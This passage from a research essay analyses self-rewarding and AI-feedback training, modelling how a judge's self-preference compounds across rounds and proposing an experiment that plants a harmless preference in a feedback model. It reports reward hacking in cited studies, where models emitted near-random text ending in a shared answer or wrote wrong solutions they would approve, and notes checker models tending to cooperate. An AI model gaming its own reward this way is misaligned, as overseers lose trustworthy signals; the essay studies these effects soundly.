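GPT-4 rated both policies higher every round, although ordinary self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth. The judges' agreement with people peaked in the second round, then fell to about where it began or slightly below. This test had 190 prompts too, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be chance. It gives no evidence that the judges keep improving, though it doesn't show that they got worse.

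A judge that isn't improving can still improve a policy, because labels that are right 63% of the time move the policy in the right direction on average in each round. But the policy may also have been moving towards GPT-4's preferences in particular. The researchers had each judge pick the best and worst of seven answers from the starting model, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two. GPT-4's agreement with the self-rewarding judge rose from 55.2% after the first round to 64.4% after the fourth, while the judge's agreement with people fell slightly. The researchers think it fell because the judge was training on model-written answers, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. They had no human labels for the model-written answers, so either explanation could be right.

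The model's bias towards higher scores clearly grew. When it compared two of its own judgments, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score it gave rose accordingly, from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Its bias towards whichever judgment came first also grew. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds, and they report that these problems held back further improvement.

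### When a preference reinforces itself

A simple calculation illustrates when this kind of growth should occur. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus λ times the log-probability that the current model gives it. Evidence that judges favour text they find predictable is mixed, so λ may be close to zero in practice. Let β be the weight of the drift penalty (τ in the earlier formulas), and let k = λ/β.

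Take two equally good styles, and let L be the log-odds of the first one, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the second's. As before, the ideal policy multiplies each style's probability under a reference model by e^(reward/β). Quality cancels because the styles are equally good, so training adds kL(t) to the reference model's log-odds. If the penalty in each round is for moving away from the previous round's model, then

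L(t+1) = L(t) + kL(t) = (1 + k)L(t).

If it is for moving away from the original model, then

L(t+1) = L(0) + kL(t).

The preference grows without limit under the first rule if k is positive. Under the second rule, it settles at L(0)/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise.

The table starts with L(0) = 0.2, a 55% to 45% split, and uses k = 0.5. For comparison, the last column shows a judge whose bias never changes. This judge adds 0.1 to the log-odds every round, with the penalty measured from the previous model.

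| Share of the first style | Self-preference, previous model as reference | Self-preference, original model as reference | Fixed bias, previous model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Round 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Round 2 | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Round 3 | 66% | 59% | 62% |
| Round 4 | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Round 5 | 82% | 60% | 67% |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart after two rounds, which is where Yuan and colleagues stopped. By the fifth round, the first case has reached 82% and is speeding up, while the second has settled at 60%.

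Differences in quality can outweigh self-preference. Suppose the second style is better by q points of reward, and the judge recognizes this. Under the first rule, the first style still gains share if λL(0) is greater than q. Both self-rewarding studies set β to 0.1, so a k of 0.5 would mean a λ of 0.05. At a 55% starting share, the first style then gains only if q is below 0.01, meaning people choose the second style at most 50.25% of the time. If the model already uses the first style 95% of the time, that limit rises to about 53.7%. As long as the judge assesses quality correctly, self-preference of this size would therefore mostly affect choices people hardly care about, and a policy could become narrower in style while its answers got better overall.

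Real training only approximates these rules. DPO learns from a few thousand pairs and stops early, so its β can't be put directly into the formula. The first rule is probably the closer match, because each round in both studies started from the previous round's model. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, answers lengthened by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The first rule would predict this acceleration, but the second round also had 75% more pairs, so a constant preference for length could explain it just as well.

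In a more striking case, the preference for higher scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* rose from 63% to 98% in one round. That multiplies the log-odds by seven, which would require a k of 6. The higher score may sometimes have been the accurate one, so this isn't a clean test, but a fixed bias wouldn't have changed.

### Training repeatedly on selected output

The fixed-bias column has a close counterpart in published theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that train on pictures people have picked from a generator's output. Midjourney, for example, offers users four images and lets them enlarge a favourite, and a public dataset collects the enlarged ones.

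If people pick from many candidates according to the Bradley-Terry formula, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and then rescales. After t rounds the multiplier is e^(tr), which is exactly the RLHF solution with a penalty weight β of 1/t, so ten rounds of picking have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 0.1. The average of e^r rises fastest when the images differ most in reward, and eventually only the highest-reward images remain. The process is slower with few candidates, since picking one of four can at most quadruple an image's probability in a round.

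The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier to pick images. The classifier favoured images it could label confidently, whatever their class. Because it was more confident about some classes than others, the classes became more and more unequal over ten rounds. When two thirds of each round's training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

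Including real data in the training set limits how far the generator drifts, much as a penalty for moving away from the original model does. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real data if selected images make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per pick. For K = 4 this means less than a quarter, although training stayed stable in the experiment with a third. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested selection distorted by attackers on CIFAR-10 and found that a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies selection by people who pick differently from one another.

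All this assumes a picker whose preferences don't depend on the generator, which is reasonable for people over a short time but not for a model that judges itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, let the reward change with the model. Their reward is the model's own log-probability and their penalty is measured from the previous round, so their setting is the first rule above with no quality term and k = 1/β. (One of their formulas prints β upside down, but the training loss gives this value.)

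Fu and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the model almost always gives a high probability to its own favourite answer, however unsure it was at the start. They describe this as overcoming a poor starting point, and as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The second description is hard to accept because, with exact training, the updates never change which answer the model favours, so the starting point still determines the outcome. The proof also requires β to be no larger than about 1/√n for n training examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a k of about 100, and a model that leans 55% to 45% towards a wrong answer becomes almost certain of it in a single round. They themselves write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

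Making a model more certain is still useful when the answer it favours is usually right. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this process sharpening. A model can't create information it doesn't have, but it is often better at checking answers than at producing them, and training can make it more likely to give the answers it would rate highly. This explains how self-rewarding can improve a model without adding knowledge, and why the gains should run out.

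### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Chat responses usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is hard to tell when sharpening turns into drift. The change is easier to see in mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned reward when its answer matched the most common one among its own attempts. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. By then the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, so its attempts matched and earned reward even when the answer was wrong.

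*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern with a reward based on the model's answers to questions about its own solutions. When the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, describes a version without training, in which a model repeatedly revises an answer using its own scores and the scores rise without the answer improving.

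These experiments support the calculation's central assumption, that a training loop can reinforce the model's own preferences and stop tracking what it was meant to measure. They don't show that a preference for predictable text causes this. Finding a loophole in the model's own judging is a different mechanism, and it appears suddenly, whereas the first rule describes steady growth. Yuan and colleagues ran too few rounds to see either effect.

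### Remedies that stay inside the loop

Several methods try to stabilise self-rewarding without outside labels. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) report that gains can fade after a few rounds in models of about 7B parameters. They suspect that bias accumulates when the model has to choose between answers of nearly equal quality. They therefore have the previous round's model rank the same answers, and the less the two rankings agree, the closer they move the training labels to 50–50. This should remove much of the noise, and it improved their results. But successive versions of a model share most of their training history, so the check would miss a bias that stays stable from round to round.

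*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses a different cause of saturation. As a model improves, all its answers get high scores, and the winner and loser in each pair become too similar for the model to learn much from them. The method takes losing answers from an older model and winning answers from a newer one. Using the older model's answers matters more, and that change alone outperforms ordinary self-rewarding. The method restores the strength of the training signal but doesn't change which qualities the judge rewards, so it could make a bias grow faster if the newer model uses the favoured style more.

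Other papers change the judging itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, because judging whole answers had worked poorly in mathematics. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) trains the judge alongside the policy. When the researchers left the judge untrained, the policy learned to exploit it. Training the judge, even on data the system had generated itself, greatly reduced this exploitation. Progress still levelled off, apparently at the limit of what the judge could verify.

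Length control worked in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* because the researchers knew which bias to look for. Choosing the pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, gave a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% using the model's own judgments. The researchers suspect that Starling favours long answers.

### What fresh human labels change

*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that self-training can't keep improving without a selection signal from outside the model's preferences. It also argues that adding a second model as a checker isn't enough, because the two models tend to end up cooperating. Human labels are the obvious outside signal for chat, but their effect depends on whether people like the style that is spreading.

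If people supply a share h of the labels in every round and are indifferent between the two styles, the reward contains roughly 1 − h of the model's self-preference, so k becomes (1 − h)k. When the reference is the previous round's model, human labels slow the growth but don't stop it. With half the labels from people, the first style reaches 65% after five rounds instead of 82%. Human labels work better when the reference is the original model. Without them, a k of 1.5 would make the preference grow without limit, but once people label more than a third of the pairs, k falls below 1 and the preference settles.

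Human labels can also counteract the model's preference for its own habits. People may accept a reassuring phrase in one reply but dislike it in every reply, as with the stock phrases in Constitutional AI. Comparisons collected before the first round can't capture that reaction, because the phrase wasn't yet common, so people have to label the model's current answers. If people label a tenth of the pairs and the model labels the rest, their dislike has to be nine times as strong as the model's self-preference to cancel it.

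*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* needed far fewer outside labels. Giving the judge the true answer for 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse, and so did 1%. This is probably because the judge approved right answers anyway, so a few prompts on which only right answers earned reward could be enough to favour them over wrong ones. Labels for style preferences can't be as certain as true answers, especially if the new labellers share the earlier ones' biases.

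## An experiment that would separate the explanations

When a policy trained on AI labels does as well as one trained on human labels, the feedback model may have judged well, repeated preferences it inherited, or followed preferences of its own. Each study so far leaves at least two of these explanations possible.

| Study | Training of the feedback model | Who judged the result | What stayed fixed | What remained open |
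|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, main runs | Base model | Crowdworkers | Little besides the RLHF procedure | Whether the AI labels helped or the new instructions did |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Instruction-tuned, no reinforcement learning | Human raters | Response pairs, starting policy | Preferences learned from example answers, or shared by all PaLM 2 models |
| AlpacaFarm | OpenAI models trained on human preferences | The same pool of models, and crowdworkers | Response pairs, starting policy | Why the models saw a ten-point gain that people didn't |
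| Sharma and colleagues' RLAIF runs | GPT-4, trained on human preferences | The same model | Prompts, base models | Whether people would rank the policies the same way |
| Preference leakage, runs with preference labels | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both post-trained | The same two models | Starting policy, response pairs | Preferences that both judges share |
| Self-rewarding | The policy itself | GPT-4, and people on 50 prompts | Training method | Whether the judge improved or drifted |
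| Chen and colleagues' base and Instruct judges | Both kinds, with no policy training | Three post-trained models | Response pairs | Whether post-training changed the judge's taste |

Even the Google comparison, the best controlled of these, had a small difference besides the labels. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels started from the same checkpoint as the policy, while the one trained on human labels started from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Each starting point improved its reward model's accuracy by about a point.

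None of these studies trained feedback models that differ only in their preference training and then trained a policy on each one's labels.

### Four feedback models

The missing experiment would start from a single base model, preferably one with public training data, such as Olmo 3's. Recent web text probably contains many chatbot answers, and researchers would want to know how many the model had read. They would use this base model to make four feedback models:

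- The base model itself, with a few worked examples of a judgement in its prompt.
- A tuned model, which has learned to imitate example answers. People must write these answers, because a chatbot's answers could carry its preferences along.
- An RLHF model, which is the tuned model after training on human comparisons.
- A planted model, which gets the same training as the RLHF model plus a harmless preference that people don't share.

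The human comparisons should have a known bias, since an inherited mistake is easier to find if we know what to look for. HH-RLHF would be suitable because its labels lean towards replies that validate the user.

The planted preference could be for spelling numbers out, so that "twenty-three" beats "23". A pilot study would first check that people choose each version about half the time when the answers are otherwise identical. The researchers would then add training pairs that differ only in how numbers are written, and always label the spelled-out version as better. The RLHF model would train on the same extra pairs, but with labels assigned by coin toss, so both models would read the same text.

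A model can have a preference that hardly affects its labels. Kim and Choi fine-tuned pairs of judges on comparisons of two animals, with the same wording for both judges but the preferred animal reversed. The judges kept their preferences in new comparisons of the animals, but in their scores for a student's text, the preference was only a quarter to two fifths as strong as in judges fine-tuned the original way. Before training any policy, the researchers should therefore confirm that the planted model picks spelled-out numbers when it labels answers.

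### Training and evaluating the policies

A starting policy with no preference training writes two answers to each prompt. All four feedback models label these pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and newly recruited people label them under the same instructions. This produces five sets of labels and five policies, one for each set. With 40,000 pairs, about as many as in Google's dialogue tasks, the new human labels would cost at least $40,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each.

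The five policies and their reward models should all start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps. The researchers should fix the stopping point in advance, because a model helped choose the snapshots in the Google study. They should also rescale the feedback models' probabilities to the same average confidence. Otherwise, the most confident model would change its policy the most, whatever its preferences.

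Training runs also differ by chance. To account for this, Kim and Choi paired runs that had the same initial weights and prompts but different judges. The movement that both runs in a pair shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect they were looking for, so they could have missed the effect in unpaired runs. They used 8 to 28 pairs for each comparison, with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Running that many pairs would be expensive for larger policies, but even three runs per set of labels would give a rough idea of the variation.

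Six evaluators then compare the finished policies and the starting policy on new prompts. They are the four feedback models, a model from another developer, and a group of people who, unlike AlpacaFarm's evaluators, supplied none of the training labels.

### What each explanation predicts

The most informative pairs are those in which people clearly prefer one answer and the suspected bias favours the other. One group of raters should find these pairs and a second should confirm them, since pairs chosen for a lopsided vote usually get a less lopsided one from new raters. With 200 confirmed pairs, the margin of error on a judge's rate of agreement with people is at most about 7 percentage points.

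| | Sound judgement | Inherited preference | Own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where people reject the validating reply | The tuned and RLHF models usually side with people | The RLHF model picks the validating reply more often than the tuned model does | The base and tuned models already pick it too often |
| Effect of RLHF on agreement with people | Rises or holds steady on all kinds of pairs | Rises where people like the validating reply, falls where they reject it | Little change on either kind |
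| Win rate of the RLAIF policy over the RLHF policy | About the same for people and models | Higher for the RLHF model than for people, and also for other models trained on similar comparisons | Higher for the feedback model and its earlier versions than for the unrelated model |

RLHF may improve a model's judgement in general, so a rise in its overall agreement with people doesn't show which explanation is right. The second row is meant to separate the explanations, because a better judge should improve on the conflicts too, whereas a judge that has only picked up the labellers' taste should get worse on them.

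More than one explanation can be true at once. The RLHF model could judge accuracy well, overrate validation because its labellers did, and favour long answers because its base model does. The experiment would estimate how much each contributes.

### What the planted preference adds

If an ordinary RLHF model favours validating replies, it may have learned this from the labels or from pretraining, or the replies may be better in ways the raters missed. Studying that model's choices more closely can't show which explanation is right. In an experiment that plants a preference, the researchers know where it came from and have a nearly identical model without it for comparison.

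They can also predict how it should affect the labels. Suppose the RLHF model matches people's preferences 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the planted model favours spelled-out numbers by 3 to 1 when two answers are otherwise equal. The odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry formula, so when people prefer the answer with spelled-out numbers, the planted model should match their preference at odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time. When people prefer the answer with numerals, the odds should be 4 to 3, or 57%. The RLHF model should match people's preferences about 80% of the time in both cases.

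The next step is to see how much of the preference reaches the policy. If the planted model's policy spells out numbers in 60% of its answers and the RLHF model's policy in 40%, the labels passed some of it on. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the effect on a judge's win rate is

win rate − 50% = (difference in how often the policies use the style) × (how often the judge picks the style − 50%).

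The planted model picks spelled-out numbers 75% of the time, so it should prefer its own policy by 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 points. People don't care whether numbers are spelled out, so the win rate from human judgments should stay at 50%. A strong preference and a large change in style therefore change the win rate only modestly, and a two-point gap in a real study could come from a style difference that readers would easily notice.

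A useful further check would be to plant the reverse preference in a second model, so that it favours numerals. Magistrali and colleagues ran a similar test by training one student on a biased judge's labels and another on the same labels with winners and losers swapped. The students moved in opposite directions relative to a control, more clearly for some preferences than for others. Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared.

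The planted preference also shows what the experiment can detect. If people and models never disagree, inheritance may be absent or the evaluation may be too insensitive to find it. Failing to detect the planted preference would suggest that the evaluation is too insensitive. Detecting it would be less conclusive, since real labellers' biases are probably weaker and harder to tell apart from quality.

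### A hypothetical result

Suppose the policy trained on the RLHF model's labels beats the policy trained on new human labels in 50% of comparisons when people judge, 52% when the unrelated model judges, and 58% when the RLHF model judges.

Both models rate the RLAIF policy at least 2 points higher than people do, so 2 points are common to them. The feedback model adds another 6 that the unrelated model doesn't share. In the three-part score, the 2 points would come from c and the 6 from b. (Win rates don't add exactly, but this close to 50% the error is negligible.)

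This assumes that the unrelated model has no relevant preferences of its own. If it has a 3-point preference against the RLAIF policy's style, the common part is really 5 points and the feedback model's own part is 3. Using several unrelated models would reduce this problem, unless they all share the same preference.

The 6 points also don't have to be self-preference. The RLHF model could have inherited them from labellers whose comparisons the other developer never used. The tuned model has the same pretraining and example answers as the RLHF model, but no preference training. If it also gives the policy 58%, the 6 points were there before RLHF. If it gives 52%, RLHF added them, through inherited preferences or some other effect of the training.

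An unreliable judge complicates this step. A base model that would otherwise give 58% will give 54% if it chooses at random on half the pairs. RLHF will seem to have added 4 points even if it only made the judge more consistent. Including pairs with known answers would show how often each model guesses.

### How many comparisons it takes

The usual calculation allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. A win rate near 50% has a variance of 0.25 per comparison, so detecting a 5-point departure takes

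(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 independent comparisons.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula for two models that answer the same questions. The formula also works for two evaluators judging the same pairs, where the important quantity is how often they disagree.

| Comparison | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| One evaluator at 55% against an even split | 784 |
| Feedback model at 58% against unrelated model at 52%, same pairs, disagreeing on 30% | about 650 |
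| The same two models on separate sets of pairs | about 1,070 each |
| Unrelated model at 52% against people at 50%, same pairs, disagreeing on 35% | about 6,900 |

Using the same pairs helps because positively correlated scores leave less random variation in the difference, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains. The 6-point gap therefore takes fairly few pairs to detect, but the 2-point gap needs about ten times as many, each with a human judgement. Unfortunately, a preference that all the models share would show up in the smaller gap.

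Having more raters judge the same pair is a poor way to add comparisons. At the level of agreement found in the Google study, three ratings of one pair are worth about 1.5 independent ones, so the equivalent of 784 independent comparisons would take about 520 prompts and 1,570 ratings. Rating 784 prompts once each would take half as many ratings. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error.

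Six policies make 15 pairings, and six evaluators judging each pairing give 90 win rates. Even with no real differences, four or five of these would look significant at the 5% level. The library's correction covers every comparison made, including unreported ones, but the researchers should also name a few main comparisons in advance.

Existing checks are much smaller. Lee and colleagues had the impression that the two policies made different mistakes, so they had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence. They found no significant difference, but with 70 pairs the margin of error on a win rate is about 12 percentage points.

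### Cheaper partial tests

Tasks with checkable answers need no raters, because an answer key shows which answer the judge should pick. Researchers can pair a wrong answer in the style a judge is thought to favour with a right answer in a plainer style. Roytburg and colleagues used answer keys in their control for self-preference. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges favoured their own wrong answers less than those of other models. A judge that does well on such a test can still have inherited preferences about tone, because a warm reply and a brisk one can both be correct.

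Researchers can test tone directly by having a model write the same content in a plain version and a validating version, and having people confirm that nothing else changed. If people choose each version half the time and a judge picks the validating one 70% of the time, the judge has a preference that people don't share. Giving the same pairs to all four feedback models would show at which stage of training that preference appears. This experiment needs no policy training and is probably the best use of a small budget.

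Hiding authorship tests only whether a model favours its own choices. In Chae and colleagues' story-ingredient test, two judges mostly gave one of two adjacent scores. The other eight rated their own selections for originality about 0.13 points lower than other models' selections, on a seven-point scale. The four feedback models could do the same task without human raters, which would show whether RLHF makes a model favour its own choices. But if all the models had inherited the same taste in stories, none would seem to favour itself.

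### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A small set of human labels can also reduce the bias in a large set of AI labels. Xia and colleagues have people label n of the pairs and a model label both those and a much larger number, N. DPO normally adjusts the policy to minimise a loss, which is high when the policy favours the answers that the labels reject. The corrected loss is

(average loss on the N pairs with AI labels) − (average over the n pairs of w × [loss with the AI label − loss with the human label]).

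The second part estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. The weight w adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model. It is larger for answers that are more typical of the AI-labelled set.

The main theorem limits how far the corrected policy's reward can fall short of the best possible. Apart from constants and a term for errors in w, the shortfall is at most about

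√(v/N) + √(vν/n),

where v measures how flexible the policy is and ν is how often the AI and human labels disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, 2,000 human labels reduce the second term as much as 10,000 would without AI help. The multiplier has a ceiling, because individual human labels are noisy. In OpenAI's summary data, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would disagree with about 17% of single labels, so each human label could count for six at most.

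Xia and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to the starting model's, and under certain conditions no standard method can estimate this more precisely. One condition is that the AI's estimates of human preferences approach the truth as the amount of data grows, so a permanently biased judge would not meet it.

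The experiments compare policies trained on mixed labels, on corrected labels and only on the labels treated as human. For the first two rows below, the researchers made the AI labels by flipping 40% of real human labels at random, then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. The last row uses the second method. The figures are win rates over reference answers when sampling is more predictable.

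| Task and source of labels | Mixed labels | Corrected | All "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small Qwen as the AI and large Qwen as the human | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Summaries, large Qwen as the AI and gpt-oss-20b as the human | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The correction recovers nearly all of the loss from random flips. But random flips are noise that favours no particular style, unlike the bias at issue here. The last row is closer to a real difference in taste because the two labellers come from different developers, and the correction recovered only about a fifth of that gap. Giving the "human" labels extra weight raised the win rate to 82.4%. No people judged any of these policies, and in the last two rows the model that stood in for people also graded the results.

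Researchers could help separate the explanations by applying the correction to the RLHF model's labels twice, once with a sample from the earlier labellers and once with a sample from new ones. Both versions should remove most of the model's own preferences, but only the new labellers' sample could remove a mistake the model inherited from the earlier labellers. A difference between the two corrected policies would therefore suggest inheritance.

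### When the raters share the bias

The experiment uses the new raters as the standard, but they may have the same biases as the people whose labels trained the judge. If both groups overrate validation, the policy trained on new human labels will also become more validating. The raters will then score the two policies equally, and the experiment will wrongly suggest that the judge's judgement is sound.

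Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences between raters. Each rater has a reliability β and prefers the first answer with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. Raters with a higher β pick the higher-reward answer more consistently. This method can identify careless raters but not a bias that all raters share, because that bias is part of the reward, and the raters who follow it most consistently appear the most reliable.

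An average can also hide disagreement. If half the raters prefer the RLAIF policy 60% of the time and the other half prefer it 40% of the time, the average is 50%, even though each group favors a different policy. The PRISM dataset records the backgrounds of its 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and collecting similar information about the raters would let researchers report results by group. They would still have to decide whose preferences the feedback model was supposed to predict.

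Experts are better at noticing factual errors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* recommends treating trained experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. But a doctor may prefer an answer written the way doctors write, even if patients find it harder to follow, so expert ratings are better for judging accuracy than tone.

Giving raters more time would test whether they keep the same preference after reading more carefully. They could check the facts and read twenty answers from each policy before choosing, which would make a repeated stock phrase easy to notice. Suppose quick raters prefer the RLAIF policy to the starting policy 65% of the time and careful raters only 58%. Careful reading should reduce random mistakes, and that alone would push the win rate further from 50%. A fall towards 50% therefore suggests that some of the policy's appeal depended on quick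 reading. Detecting a 5-point change between separate groups of raters would take about 1,570 comparisons in each group.

For some tasks, researchers can measure outcomes without asking anyone which answer is better. They can run a program, or have people read only a summary and answer questions about the original post. If the RLAIF policy's summaries win more comparisons but leave readers knowing less, the raters and the feedback model probably share a preference for something other than information. Liu and colleagues point out that checkable rewards capture only a narrow part of quality and leave out tone and style. People still have to judge whether a reply is too reassuring, preferably after reading many replies from the same policy.
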